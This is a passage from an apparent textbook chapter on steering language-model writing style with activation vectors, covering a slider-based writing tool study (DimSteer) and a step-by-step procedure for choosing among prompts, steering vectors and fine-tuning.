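According to the same textbook, companies shape the default character of leading models mainly through training, and fine-tuning on personality data is more robust than prompting and works better than activation steering. The laboratory research on steering described here is closer to testing than to product design. Three of the five people who wrote *The Assistant Axis* work at Anthropic, but they steered models made by Google, Alibaba and Meta, and they recommend further research on keeping a model's character stable. The internal users at Google DeepMind described in the 2025 report by Kurzeja and a co-author went back to system prompts once Gemini improved. None of this is evidence that a major chatbot uses style vectors in normal operation.

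### DimSteer: style sliders for writers

Providers can let users control a vector. In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) built a writing tool that shows one to three style sliders next to a draft. The sliders depend on the writing task. For example, an urgent message to colleagues had sliders for urgency, formality and directness.

The tool finds its sliders without contrast pairs:

1. Qwen3.5-4B writes 30 versions of the requested text.
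2. The software averages each version's activations at layer 21.
3. PCA finds up to three directions along which the 30 averages vary most.
4. Another model compares texts from the two ends of each direction and gives it a name.

Centred PCA suits this purpose, because the aim is to find differences among the versions rather than a shift they share. Moving a slider adds

slider value × length of activation × direction

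to the activation of each new token. The values run from −1.5 to 1.5. If the direction is at right angles to the activation, the maximum turns it by 56 degrees, which is a strong shift. Writers can also type in a style of their own, and the software then computes a mean-difference vector for it.

Sixteen people revised texts with the sliders and, separately, by typing instructions to the same model. They took 3.2 minutes per task with the sliders and 5.7 with typed instructions, and their median ratings of mental demand were 2 and 5 out of 7, respectively. They rated their success equally high with both methods. All 16 found the suggested styles relevant, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for them.

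Nine people felt more in control with the sliders and seven with prompts. They were evenly split, eight to eight, on which they would rather use for their own writing. They gave a median of only 4.5 out of 7 to the statement that sliders changed nothing except what the label described. Most kept checking a view that marked the changes in the text.

The study doesn't show that the benefit came from vectors. The sliders suggested styles, while the prompt box was empty, so a list of clickable instructions might have saved as much effort. Mallavarapu and Gu partly addressed this by asking eight other people to compare the slider names with names suggested by a chatbot. They judged 81% of the slider names and 84% of the chatbot's names useful, but they judged a larger share of the slider names both useful and unexpected (29% compared with 17%). They saw only the names, so a test with two working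 interfaces is still missing.

The tool is a good example of how to present a vector transparently, because the user can see that steering is active, compare the result with the original and reset it.

### A decision procedure

1. Start with a prompt, even if vectors are available. If a sentence can describe the style, write an instruction. This is also the better choice for a named subject or a device such as rhyme. If the style is hard to describe, use three to five samples on varied topics, with the outline or question for each one where possible.
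2. If text entry is the only access, improve the prompt by changing the samples, their order or the wording. If it still fails and the provider offers fine-tuning, consider that next.
3. If the software can modify activations, look for a specific problem that a vector could solve. Good reasons include copied sentences, a separate style for each of many users, or the need for a slider. If users must be able to read and edit the setting, keep the prompt.
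4. Choose the kind of vector by the material available:
   - With only a description of a trait, compute a persona vector.
   - With a few samples by one author, have the model write a neutral version of each and average the differences.
   - With hundreds of labelled texts, use the mean difference, and make sure each topic is equally common in both sets.
   - With a prompt that works but is too long, train a vector on its successful outputs.
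5. Choose fine-tuning if the change should apply to every request, there is plenty of training data and nobody needs to switch the style off.
6. Put the chosen method and the best prompt through the same acceptance test. If neither passes, try an instruction with a weak vector, since that combination gave the strongest control over summaries.
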